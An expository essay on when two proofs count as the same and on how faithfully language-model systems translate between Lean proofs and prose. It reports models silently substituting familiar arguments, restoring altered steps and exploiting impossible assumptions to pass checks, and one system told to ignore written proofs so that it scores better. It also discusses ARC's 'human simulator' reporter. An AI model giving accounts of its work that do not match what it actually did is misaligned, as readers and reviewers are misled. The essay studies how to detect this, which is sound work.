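In 1971 the logician Dag Prawitz proposed an intermediate criterion, by which two formal proofs are the same if removing all their detours leaves the same proof, called the normal form. A detour builds something only to take it apart again. For example, given a proof a of P and a proof b of Q, one could form the pair (a, b), which proves "P and Q", and then take its first member as a proof of P. Removing this detour leaves a, so the two proofs of P are the same by Prawitz's criterion.

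The criterion doesn't make all proofs of a statement equal, though. From the assumption "P and P", one can get P by taking either member of the pair:

```lean
fun h : P ∧ P => h.left
fun h : P ∧ P => h.right
```

Neither proof has a detour to remove, so they count as different. Lean treats them as equal because of proof irrelevance.

Prawitz's criterion works well in such small cases, but it also treats lemmas as detours. Someone who proves the sum formula for every n and then applies it to n = 100 has gone through a general statement to reach a particular one. Removing this detour and unfolding the induction leaves a hundred steps, starting from the sum up to 0 and ending with the sum up to 100, and no general formula. According to Došen's *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality*, the logician Solomon Feferman objected that a proof through a general statement contains more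 information than the version without it. Prawitz replied that he regards a proof as the result of certain operations, not as a collection of sentences.

Feferman's objection seems right for anyone who wants to read the proof. Straßburger adds that a one-page proof can have a normal form too large to fit in the universe. A mathematician would hardly accept that a short proof with three clever lemmas is the same as an enormous one without them, since finding the lemmas is most of the work.

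Joachim Lambek suggested a different criterion, based on how far one can generalize each proof. Like Prawitz's criterion, it separates the two proofs of P from "P and P", because taking the left member still proves P from "P and Q" and taking the right member doesn't. But the two criteria disagree about reuse. To prove "P implies P, and P implies P", one can prove "P implies P" once and use it for both halves, or write out a proof for each half. Prawitz's criterion equates these versions because they have the same normal form. Lambek's separates them, because only the version with two written-out proofs still works if one half becomes "Q implies Q". Lemma extraction similarly replaces two copies of a passage with one lemma, and most mathematicians would say that this doesn't change the argument.

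Mathematicians' own judgements are looser than either criterion. In *Developing new picture proofs*, Sangwin and Tanswell look for the "essence" of a proof, meaning its fundamental idea. To prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n², each independently wrote an algebraic version of a picture in which the odd numbers form zigzags that fit together into a square. For n = 4, both versions split the odd numbers into 1 + 5 = 6 and 3 + 7 = 10. Tanswell got totals like these from the formula for 1 + 2 + ... + n. Sangwin rewrote them as 1 + 2 + 3 and 1 + 2 + 3 + 4, reversed the shorter list and added the two lists in columns, each of which comes to 4.

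Sangwin and Tanswell found their versions substantially different, though one could equally stress that both use the same split. They conclude that translating proofs between styles is not a promising way to find out what makes proofs the same, because translation is itself creative. Experts can also give mixed answers about larger proofs. *Only one proof*, a 2009 post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, answers "Yes and no" to the question of whether two computer-assisted proofs of the four-colour theorem are essentially the same.

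### Following Euclid sentence by sentence

It is easier to test whether a formal proof follows one particular text. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) runs this test for Euclid's *Elements*. Its system, PISTIS, uses a language model to translate Euclid's proofs into Lean.

One example is Proposition 6 of Book I, which states that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Suppose the angles at B and C are equal but AB is longer than AC. Euclid cuts off a piece DB of AB that is as long as AC, then joins D to C. The triangles DBC and ACB have two pairs of equal sides with equal angles between them, so by an earlier proposition the triangles are equal. This is absurd, because DBC is only a part of ACB.

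Lean also accepts a much shorter proof, which places a mirror image of the triangle on top of the original and concludes that AB = AC. This proof uses none of Euclid's construction. A version from an earlier project, LeanEuclid, keeps Euclid's proof by contradiction, but it works through both possible cases where Euclid treats only one. It also proves many of his sentences with a powerful tactic, which may use different reasoning from his.

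PISTIS first cuts Euclid's text into segments. Each segment makes one assertion, sometimes under stated assumptions. For example, "if AB is unequal to AC then one of them is greater" has the assumption AB ≠ AC and the assertion that AB > AC or AC > AB. The proof of Proposition 6 contains eleven such assertions. The model writes a Lean formula for each assumption and assertion but leaves the proofs blank for now. Mao and colleagues define faithfulness by five conditions:

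| Condition | What it requires | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The segments, put together in order, give back Euclid's text. | Program |
| Atomicity | Each segment makes a single assertion. | Human expert |
| Atomic faithfulness | Each Lean formula means the same as the words it translates. | Human expert |
| Order | The assertions occur in Lean in the same order as in the text. | Program |
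| Citation | Any proposition that a segment cites occurs in Lean before that segment's assertion. | Program |

The model then proves the assertions one after another. It may add steps between them but may not change or reorder them. If an automatic solver can't prove an assertion within 30 seconds, the model proposes smaller lemmas and proves those first. In a trial on 15 propositions, the model completed all 15 with this procedure. Without it, the same model completed six, with up to 12 hours for each attempt.

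Mao and colleagues call the five conditions necessary but not sufficient. A Lean proof of Proposition 6 could meet all five and look like Euclid's proof, yet rely on a different argument. After assuming that AB and AC differ, it could use the mirror image to reach a contradiction immediately. Since anything follows from a contradiction, it could then list Euclid's remaining assertions in the right order and justify each in a few words. It would have to mention the propositions that Euclid cites, but the citation condition doesn't require it to use them. There is no sign that PISTIS did this, and its tools guard against some shortcuts.

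In the published evaluation, fourteen people who knew Lean and geometry compared translations of 30 propositions from Book I with Euclid's text, without knowing which system had produced which translation. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how well the Lean proof followed Euclid's argument, PISTIS averaged 4.52 and LeanEuclid 3.68. The reviewers thought PISTIS represented the text better in 73% of comparisons. A language model that assessed all 48 propositions in Book I rated PISTIS better on 26 and LeanEuclid better on five, with 17 ties. The human ratings are better evidence, because the model that judged the proofs and the model that wrote them were both versions of Claude Opus.

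Following the text closely also exposed its faults. Mao and colleagues marked 52 gaps in 92 propositions from the first three books. Proposition 35 of Book III, for instance, concerns two lines that cross inside a circle. Euclid proves it when both lines pass through the centre and when neither does, but omits the case where only one does. Two of the gaps are wrong references in the edition they used. One cites the proposition about halving an angle where the text halves a line. A prover that could choose its own proof might have repaired such faults without anyone noticing, as Aristotle did with the faulty rule in Erdős problem 650.

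### Comparing what depends on what

In *ProofFlow*, Cabral, Do and colleagues (2025) try to preserve the dependencies between a proof's steps rather than the order of its sentences, which is often more a matter of taste. Their system, also called ProofFlow, uses a language model to read a written proof and draw its dependency graph. It then turns each step into a separate Lean lemma whose only hypotheses are the facts the graph lists for that step. By contrast, a step introduced with `have` in an ordinary Lean proof may use everything established before it.

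That freedom can lead the model to take shortcuts. In one example, the written proof derives step L3 from step L2, but when Cabral and colleagues gave the model all the earlier steps, it derived L3 from L1. The Lean file still proved L2, but nothing used it, so a list of the file's claims would have looked complete.

Cabral and colleagues score a translation with n steps by

```
ProofScore = (f₁·c₁·d₁ + f₂·c₂·d₂ + ... + fₙ·cₙ·dₙ) / n
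```

For each step, f is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the Lean statement matches the words. The factor c is 1 if Lean accepts the step, and d is 1 if the step has the right dependencies; otherwise each is 0. A step that scores 0 on any of these contributes nothing. Several graphs can count as right, because one person may treat 1 + 13 + 5 = 14 + 5 = 19 as one step and another as two.

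ProofFlow scored 0.545 on 184 undergraduate problems, and 0.417 when every step could use all the earlier ones. Translating a whole proof at once scored 0.123, and an older step-by-step method scored 0.072.

Part of ProofFlow's advantage, 0.545 against 0.417, comes from how the score is calculated, although Lean also accepted more of its steps. The score sets d to 1 for every step when ProofFlow enforces its graph, but otherwise a language model decides the value and can find mistakes. Enforcing the graph also doesn't guarantee that a step uses the facts it receives. As Mao and colleagues object, a lemma may list L2 among its hypotheses while its tactics prove the result without it.

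### An instruction to ignore the written proof

Some systems that translate proofs don't try to keep the original argument when Lean offers an easier one. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first rewrites a written proof in a "Lean-friendly" form. One model then turns the result into a sequence of goal states, and another finds tactics that lead from each state to the next. If the variables in a problem can take only finitely many values, the rewriting prompt advises the model to ignore the original proof and go through the cases.

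One problem concerns natural numbers a, m and c that add up to 12, and asks for a proof that

```
amc + am + mc + ac ≤ 112
```

The written proof rewrites the left side as (a + 1)(m + 1)(c + 1) − 13. The three factors add up to 15, so their product is largest when each is 5, which gives a maximum of 125 − 13 = 112. The Lean proof bounds each number by 12 and checks all 2,197 combinations of values from 0 to 12, of which only 91 have the right sum. It doesn't use the factorization, so it doesn't explain why 112 is the maximum.

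Another problem asks for a proof that m + n ≥ 60 if m and n have greatest common divisor 6 and least common multiple 126. A person might write m = 6a and n = 6b, where a and b have no common factor and ab = 21. Then a and b are either 1 and 21 or 3 and 7, so the smallest possible value of m + n is 6(3 + 7) = 60. The system's rewritten proof instead assumes that m + n < 60 and uses Lean to check every pair of numbers below 60.

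Wang and colleagues state that enumeration suits Lean "without altering the informal proof's content". That is hard to accept, since only the theorem is left of the written proof. The advice still makes sense for their purpose, because they count how many theorems Lean accepts, and a substituted proof counts in full. The full system solved 69.2% of the test problems in miniF2F, compared with 62.1% when it worked from the original proofs with slightly fewer attempts.

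In these examples, a faithful prose version of the Lean proof would say that one checks all the cases, which is correct but dull. The temptation is the reverse of the usual one, because here it is to make the argument more elegant. A language model that wrote out the elegant factorization would be describing a proof that isn't in the file.

### From a formal proof to prose

PISTIS and ProofFlow both start from prose, but some of their checks also work on prose written from a Lean proof. The most useful is atomic faithfulness, which checks that each assertion in the text has a counterpart in the formal proof with the same meaning. PISTIS allows the formal proof to contain further steps, so the prose can omit steps and still pass. This check would flag the columns in the pairing argument for the sum formula, which have no counterpart in the script.

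The opposite requirement, that every formal step have a counterpart in the prose, would be a mistake, because only a verbalization could meet it and good prose leaves out most of a formal proof. But with no limit on omissions, a text could pass while saying almost nothing. "The theorem follows by induction and some algebra" accurately describes the script for the sum formula, but also a great many other scripts. Omissions therefore need a separate measure, perhaps a list of key points like the one Hattori and colleagues drew up for each textbook proof. Someone still has to decide which points are key, and for a machine's proof there is no textbook to take them from.

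The order condition doesn't carry over well to formal proofs rendered as prose. Sledgehammer reverses many of a prover's steps to produce direct proofs, and a good writer may move a construction to where the reader will see its purpose. Dependency graphs can still be compared after such changes. They are also easier to get when the source is a formal proof, because a program can extract the facts used in each step of a Lean proof from the proof term, while ProofFlow needs a model to infer them from prose. A reader must still work out the graph for the prose version.

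The comparison must also allow for omitted steps. If Lean derives B from A and C from B, prose that goes straight from A to C still preserves C's dependence on A, even though the formal graph has no direct arrow between them. *LeanSide* handles a similar difference in the level of detail by letting one sentence of a student's proof correspond to several formal claims.

The level of detail at which two proofs are compared can decide the result. The script for the sum formula and the pairing argument both prove the doubled claim first and derive the formula from it, while the readable induction proof never mentions twice the sum. A comparison of the main claims alone would therefore rate the pairing argument, which is a substitute, above the induction proof, which follows the script. To give the right answer, the comparison must also cover how each text proves its main claim, and must treat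 the formula for k and its double as the same hypothesis. In a ten-line script, it is easy to see that one extra level of detail is enough.

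## Replacing the machine's argument with a familiar one

A language model that translates a Lean proof into English may substitute a different argument, as one did with the false Lipschitz argument for the exponential function. Single examples don't show how often this happens or why. A model might recognize the theorem and give its familiar proof, guess the steps that an automated tactic leaves out, omit the original argument when summarizing, or have learned from graders who accept a different proof. Researchers have tested parts of all four explanations, but mostly on related tasks.

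### Where the other proof comes from

A model can recognize a theorem from its name or, if the result is famous, from its formal statement alone. The best evidence on what models do next comes from translation in the opposite direction, from prose to Lean. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) changed one number, symbol or step in written solutions to contest problems and had seven systems translate the results into Lean. If a proof went from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, they might change the 14 to 16. A faithful translation would keep the 16, although it is wrong.

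Five of the seven systems followed the altered number or symbol in an average of 6.3% of the outputs that clearly showed one version or the other, and restored the original in the rest. ProofBridge and ProofFlow, the two built for translating proofs, followed the alteration in 41.8% and 26.1% of such outputs. In one case, a step in the altered proof rewrote 4 as 5², but ProofBridge wrote 4 = 2².

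All seven systems followed changes to the theorem's statement more often than changes to its proof. The table gives the percentages for two of them on miniF2F.

| System | Number changed in proof | Number changed in statement | Symbol changed in proof | Symbol changed in statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofBridge | 39.4 | 78.6 | 44.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 22.8 | 8.3 | 23.3 |

Gui and colleagues conclude that the systems tend to prove the theorem in their own way instead of translating the given proof. Gemini, a general-purpose model from Google, even changed most of the altered statements back to the originals. It may have recalled them, though the unaltered proof below each statement also revealed the original.

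These figures probably exaggerate the danger for translation from Lean into prose. The systems were asked for Lean code that compiles, and a derivation of 2x = 16 from 2x + 3 = 17 does not compile, so restoring the original was often the only way to produce working code. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) removed this incentive in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 steps from written solutions, altered each to make it invalid, and asked eight systems to state it in Lean without a proof. A separate prover then tried to prove or refute the statements.

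Systems trained for translation still turned many invalid steps into provable statements. One step concerned a number x with 3ˣ = 5, and the altered version replaced the correct value, 45, with 51. The translator Kimina declared x a natural number in the altered version, though it had declared x a real number in the correct one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the wrong conclusion followed from an impossible assumption. General-purpose models made such silent corrections much less often, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most faithful systems in the test. The tasks differ in other ways, but Gemini seems able to preserve an error when it isn't asked for a working proof.

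Translation into prose has no such requirement, and a proof that Lean has accepted contains no errors to repair. The experimental evidence that models restore familiar content therefore applies only to translation into Lean. It is still an inference that they do the same when writing English, and that they do it because they recognize the theorem.

Automated tactics can also lead a translator to substitute a familiar argument, because a script that has only `simp` or `nlinarith` doesn't give the reason a step holds. Gui and colleagues ran a similar test by deleting a step's justification and keeping its result. On miniF2F, the seven systems supplied their own derivation in 57% to 86% of the cases the researchers could classify. This shows that models fill gaps, but they may have worked out the missing reason instead of remembering it. Readers often want the gap filled, and the text misleads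 them only if it presents the model's reason as the one Lean used. A translator can avoid some of the guessing, since Lean can list the lemmas that a `simp` call used, and the proof term contains the remaining steps.

There is less evidence that summaries keep whatever looks familiar. In *ProofTeller*, Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues gave nine models computer-generated logical proofs about cell biology, recipes and drone flights, and asked for the most important steps. They placed each step on a scale from 0, the conclusion, to 1, the deepest premise. Two graduate students chose steps from throughout the proofs, at an average position of about 0.4. Most of the models chose steps close to the conclusion.

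This preference is for a position in the proof and need not involve familiarity. It could still lead to substitution, because the end of a proof often fits several arguments. The script for the sum formula and the pairing argument both finish by halving n(n + 1), so a writer who had kept only that part could supply either beginning. Length may also matter. Hattori and colleagues partly attribute the outside reasoning in some of their single-pass summaries to the amount of text the model had to process at once.

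Graders could encourage substitution by rewarding prose that resembles a textbook. The available experiments show something slightly different, that graders can give well-presented proofs more marks than the mathematics deserves. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that a model grading without a reference solution or marking scheme gave weak proofs an average of 1.7 points too many out of a possible 7. Of the 20 largest disagreements over scores, 80% involved proofs with a sophisticated presentation and fundamental logical errors.

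Fair grading does not prevent substitution either. *QEDBENCH* (2026) instructed human graders to judge whether a proof is sound and to give full credit for a method that differs from the reference solution. That rule is right for an exam, but applied to translation it would give full marks to the pairing argument as an account of the induction script. Training a model on such grades would reward it no more for rendering the proof in the file than for substituting another sound proof, though nobody seems to have measured whether this training makes substitution more common.

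A model translating a machine proof may replace its argument with a method the model tends to use, rather than a textbook proof. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, sorted solutions to contest problems by technique and found that 24% of the models' correct solutions matched none of the human solutions they had collected. For GPT-5.4 in geometry, the figure was 47.3%. Models often use coordinates, trigonometry or complex numbers where people look for a construction. The collection of human solutions was incomplete, so these techniques may not be new. But someone who checks a translation only for the textbook argument could miss this kind of substitution.

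### An experiment that is still missing

No published experiment seems to have given a model an unusual formal proof of a well-known theorem and recorded which argument the model's prose contained. The closest is part of *ProofTeller*, in which Jobanputra and colleagues had two models write short explanations of a conclusion, once from the full formal proof and once from only the premises that the conclusion needs. Seven experts compared the results and did not always find a clear winner.

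| Subject | Comparisons | Full proof gave the better text | Premises alone gave the better text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 40 | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| Recipes | 40 | 20.0% | 17.5% |
| Drone flights | 40 | 82.5% | 7.5% |
| All | 120 | 40.0% | 23.3% |

In two of the three subjects, the models did about as well or better without the proof, so a good explanation is poor evidence that its writer used the proof. However, the models were small and their explanations were supposed to be at most about 20 words long, so the percentages may not hold for mathematical papers.

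A direct experiment could use the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. The familiar proof is Euclid's, which uses a prime factor of a number like n! + 1. A less familiar one uses the Fermat numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on, where each number after the first is 2 more than the product of all the earlier ones. A prime that divided two of these numbers would also divide 2, which is impossible because they are all odd. Each Fermat number therefore has a prime factor that none of the others has, and since there are infinitely many Fermat numbers, there are infinitely many primes.

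The model would receive this proof in Lean, with neutral names for the theorem and its lemmas and no comments. The Fermat-number proof may also be in its training data, so a correct account wouldn't show that the model had used the file. Changing a lemma helps test this. If each number is 4 more than the product of the earlier ones, the list becomes 3, 7, 25, 529 and so on. A prime that divided two of these would have to divide 4, but the numbers are all odd. The altered proof is valid but unlikely to be in any textbook. If the model's prose still mentions Fermat numbers, or says that the prime must divide 2 because 2 is the difference between a number and the product of the earlier ones, that part came from something other than the file.

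Several versions would help to separate the possible causes:

| What the model receives | What the result would measure |
|---|---|
| Only the theorem | The argument it writes by default |
| The Fermat-number proof with its usual names | How much the file changes that default |
| The same proof with neutral names | The effect of recognizing a name |
| The neutral version with 2 changed to 4 | Whether the prose follows the details |
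| The altered version with the divisibility step inside one tactic | The effect of a gap |

A model might still recognize the theorem from its statement alone, so a further version could replace the word "prime" with an unfamiliar but equivalent definition. Mathematicians would classify the argument in each text without knowing which version it came from. If a model wrote Euclid's proof in 95 of 100 runs when given only the theorem and in 40 of 100 when given the Fermat-number file, the file would clearly affect which proof the model wrote, but the model would still often substitute Euclid's proof for the one in the file.

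The experiment would need unfamiliar proofs of many theorems, and these are now fairly cheap to produce. *Ablation and the Meno* (Fan and DeDeo, 2026) describes a system called Meno that proves the same theorem in Lean repeatedly. Researchers can withhold chosen tactics from it and restrict the lemmas it may use. It produced 183 proofs of three theorems from a textbook by Terence Tao, for 50 cents to three dollars each. All of them were far from Tao's own Lean proofs by a measure based on a language model's internal states. That measure may reflect coding style as much as ideas, so a person would have to confirm that the proofs use different arguments.

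### Why a round trip proves little

A round trip turns the prose back into a formal proof and has Lean check it. This sounds like a strict test, but the sum formula shows how easily a substitution survives it. Suppose a model receives the induction script and writes the pairing argument. Another model then formalizes the pairing argument, with these main claims:

```lean
have reversed : ∑ i ∈ Finset.range (n + 1), (n - i) = ∑ i ∈ Finset.range (n + 1), i
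have columns : ∑ i ∈ Finset.range (n + 1), (i + (n - i)) = (n + 1) * n
have doubled : 2 * ∑ i ∈ Finset.range (n + 1), i = n * (n + 1)
```

Lean's sum starts at 0, so there are n + 1 columns that each add up to n, instead of n columns that each add up to n + 1. Once the three claims are justified, Lean accepts the proof, and a comparison program confirms that the new file proves exactly the original theorem. The round trip has succeeded, and the new proof does not contain the induction on n that made up the original.

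*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses a round trip to check translations of statements. It translates a text into formal language, back into ordinary language and into formal language again, then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. The paper treats equivalence as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful translation. When the round trip is applied to a proof, Lean's approval is even weaker evidence of faithfulness, because Lean doesn't compare the new argument with the old one.

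A direct comparison may work better even for statements. *claimcheck* (2026) cites a test on hand-labelled Lean statements, scored by F1, which combines how many cases a test finds with how often it is right. A model scored 0.65 when it judged each statement through a round trip and 0.85 when it saw the original text and the Lean statement side by side.

Translating the prose back into a formal proof can also change the argument. The system by Wang and colleagues may check all cases instead of following the written proof, and it writes a new proof in ordinary language if the given one is entirely non-rigorous. With such a formalizer, a vague account could pass because the system supplied an unrelated proof.

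Formalization is hard, so a failed round trip may reflect the formalizer's limits more than any fault in the prose. Students using *LeanSide* wrote 56 fully correct proofs, but the system marked 11 of them as containing an error and another four as incomplete. In the round trips for theorem statements in *ITPEval* (2026), Lean accepted only 10.8% of the first formalizations and 11.4% of those made after translation into prose.

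Round trips are still worth running because they can catch some errors. If the prose leaves out a condition of the theorem, as the first version of Sothanaphan's paper did, comparing the formal statements should reveal the omission. A round trip may also reveal a false lemma, unless the formalizer repairs it.

### Looking inside the new proof

A stronger test has to examine how the new proof works. Comparing theorem statements raises a similar problem. Any two true theorems imply each other, even if one is about primes and the other is about triangles, because each has a proof that does not use the other. Proving that two formal statements are equivalent is therefore not enough to show that they express the same thing. In *SemantEq* (2026), when prompts asked only for a proof that compiles, a model proved that each statement implies the other for about two in five pairs that people should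 not regard as equivalent.

*SemantEq* deals with this by reading the proof term and accepting only a few kinds of step. Its audit accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs and, with the best prompt, certified 330 of the 407 equivalent ones. A search without a language model certified 266.

The same idea could strengthen a round trip for proofs. Someone would list the original's main lemmas, and a program would check whether the new proof term uses them. For the sum formula, the list might contain the rule that splits off the last term and the induction step for twice the sum, and the pairing proof would fail the check. This works only if the program counts only what the new proof uses directly. If it also follows every library lemma down to the axioms, it will find induction there, as Aaron Liu pointed out, and may wrongly accept the pairing proof.

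A proof can also mention a lemma without needing it. The program should therefore delete unused claims, as AXLE's clean-up tool does, before the audit. A formalizer could still add a useless detour through the required lemma. Testing whether the theorem logically depends on the lemma can't rule this out, because a true theorem doesn't depend on any particular way of proving it.

The list of lemmas also has to suit the purpose. *AIProver* defines a faithful formal proof as one that follows the written proof's strategy, including its intermediate lemmas, and adds no assumptions. A judge makes this comparison. Good prose may merge two lemmas or cite a standard theorem that the formal file proves at length, and an audit should allow this.

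Another approach is to link every paragraph to the code it describes. Someone comparing the pairing argument with the induction script would then find no lines that reverse the sum. Each paragraph can be checked separately, so several people can divide up a long text. This check also catches substitutions that a list of main lemmas would miss, such as a new proof of a supporting result. The links need checking too, because a model that wrote an unfaithful paragraph can easily attach a plausible link to it.

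One could test the links by translating each paragraph's claim into Lean separately and comparing the result with the linked statement, using an audit like *SemantEq*'s. On *SemantEq*'s test set, the audit failed to certify about a fifth of the matching pairs. In a paper with 14 lemmas, like Sothanaphan's, a similar rate would leave two or three correct matches for a person to check. Dependency graphs could then help check how the matched statements fit together.

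The altered-lemma test from the proposed experiment could also become a routine check on a translator. Unlike a round trip, it tests whether the prose depends on the file. The tester changes a lemma, makes sure that Lean still accepts the proof, and generates the prose again. A faithful translator should change the text where the lemma matters and leave the rest of the argument alone. Finding a change that keeps a long proof valid takes some skill, and the result applies most clearly to the altered part.

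### When a familiar proof will do

Substitution can help the reader. Someone who wants only to see that the sum formula holds may be better off with the pairing argument than with a faithful account of the Lean script. Lean's check gives certainty, and the familiar proof adds a reason that the reader can follow and repeat. Even a faithful paper contains small substitutions of this kind. For example, Sothanaphan cites the Chernoff bound instead of following its derivation in Lean, which most readers will prefer.

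A reader may want to extend the result to 1² + 2² + ... + n². The induction proof adapts if the reader already has the formula, n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6. The pairing argument doesn't, because the columns no longer have equal sums. For n = 3, the first two columns are 1² + 3² = 10 and 2² + 2² = 8. Pairing does find the formula for the original sum, which induction needs in advance. A reader given a different proof from the machine's may therefore conclude that the machine's method can't do something it can, or that it can do something it can't.

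The reader may also care which assumptions a proof uses. Fan and DeDeo classify 57% of Lean's tactics as needing no additional axioms and 14% as able to bring in the axiom of choice. Two proofs of the same theorem may use different axioms, so a familiar proof that uses the axiom of choice would misrepresent a formal proof that avoids it.

For a new theorem, the machine's idea may be the main reason to read the proof. Replacing part of it with a known argument could make the proof look less original than it is, or hide the step that specialists would want to reuse. People who maintain the Lean code also need an explanation that matches it. If a library update breaks the induction script, an explanation about reversed columns will send them looking for code that isn't there.

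Most of these objections disappear if the writer labels the familiar proof as an alternative to the machine's. This takes only one sentence, but the writer has to know that the proof is an alternative. When a language model makes the substitution, often nobody knows that the original argument was replaced.

### Translating the file or predicting what readers expect

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, described a closely related problem in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. Its developers train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can reward correct answers only where people can judge them.

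The reporter could learn to translate what the predictor knows into answers, which would make it what the report calls a direct translator. Or it could learn to work out what a person would believe after watching the footage, which would make it a human simulator. As long as the footage is reliable, both give the same answers and earn the same rewards. But if a thief replaces the diamond with a picture in front of the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator says the diamond is safe because a person watching the screen would think so.

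A model that writes up Lean proofs could learn either to translate the file or to produce the proof a mathematician would expect. On Mathlib's proof that there are infinitely many primes, both would give similar results, because the file contains Euclid's argument. The results would differ if the file contained the Fermat-number proof instead. Training and testing on ordinary library proofs therefore can't distinguish the two behaviors very well, however many proofs one uses.

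The human simulator in the vault gives a false answer, whereas a substituted proof may be entirely correct. People can also inspect the formal proof. The predictor's knowledge is somewhere in a neural network, in a form that people may be unable to read, but a Lean file contains the whole argument in a language with exact rules. If two people disagree about a paragraph, they can settle the matter by looking at the goal states in the file.

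This advantage applies only to what the file contains. A model's explanation of why the machine used this argument may be as hard to check as the reporter's answers about the vault.

Inspection also takes time, and reviewers may not have enough to check all of a very long proof. Random checks can help. If 5% of the paragraphs in a text of 1,000 paragraphs contain substitutions, comparing 60 random paragraphs with the code gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if the only substitution is in the paragraph with the main idea, the same check has only a 6% chance of including it. Reviewers should therefore check the most important paragraphs and a random sample of the rest.
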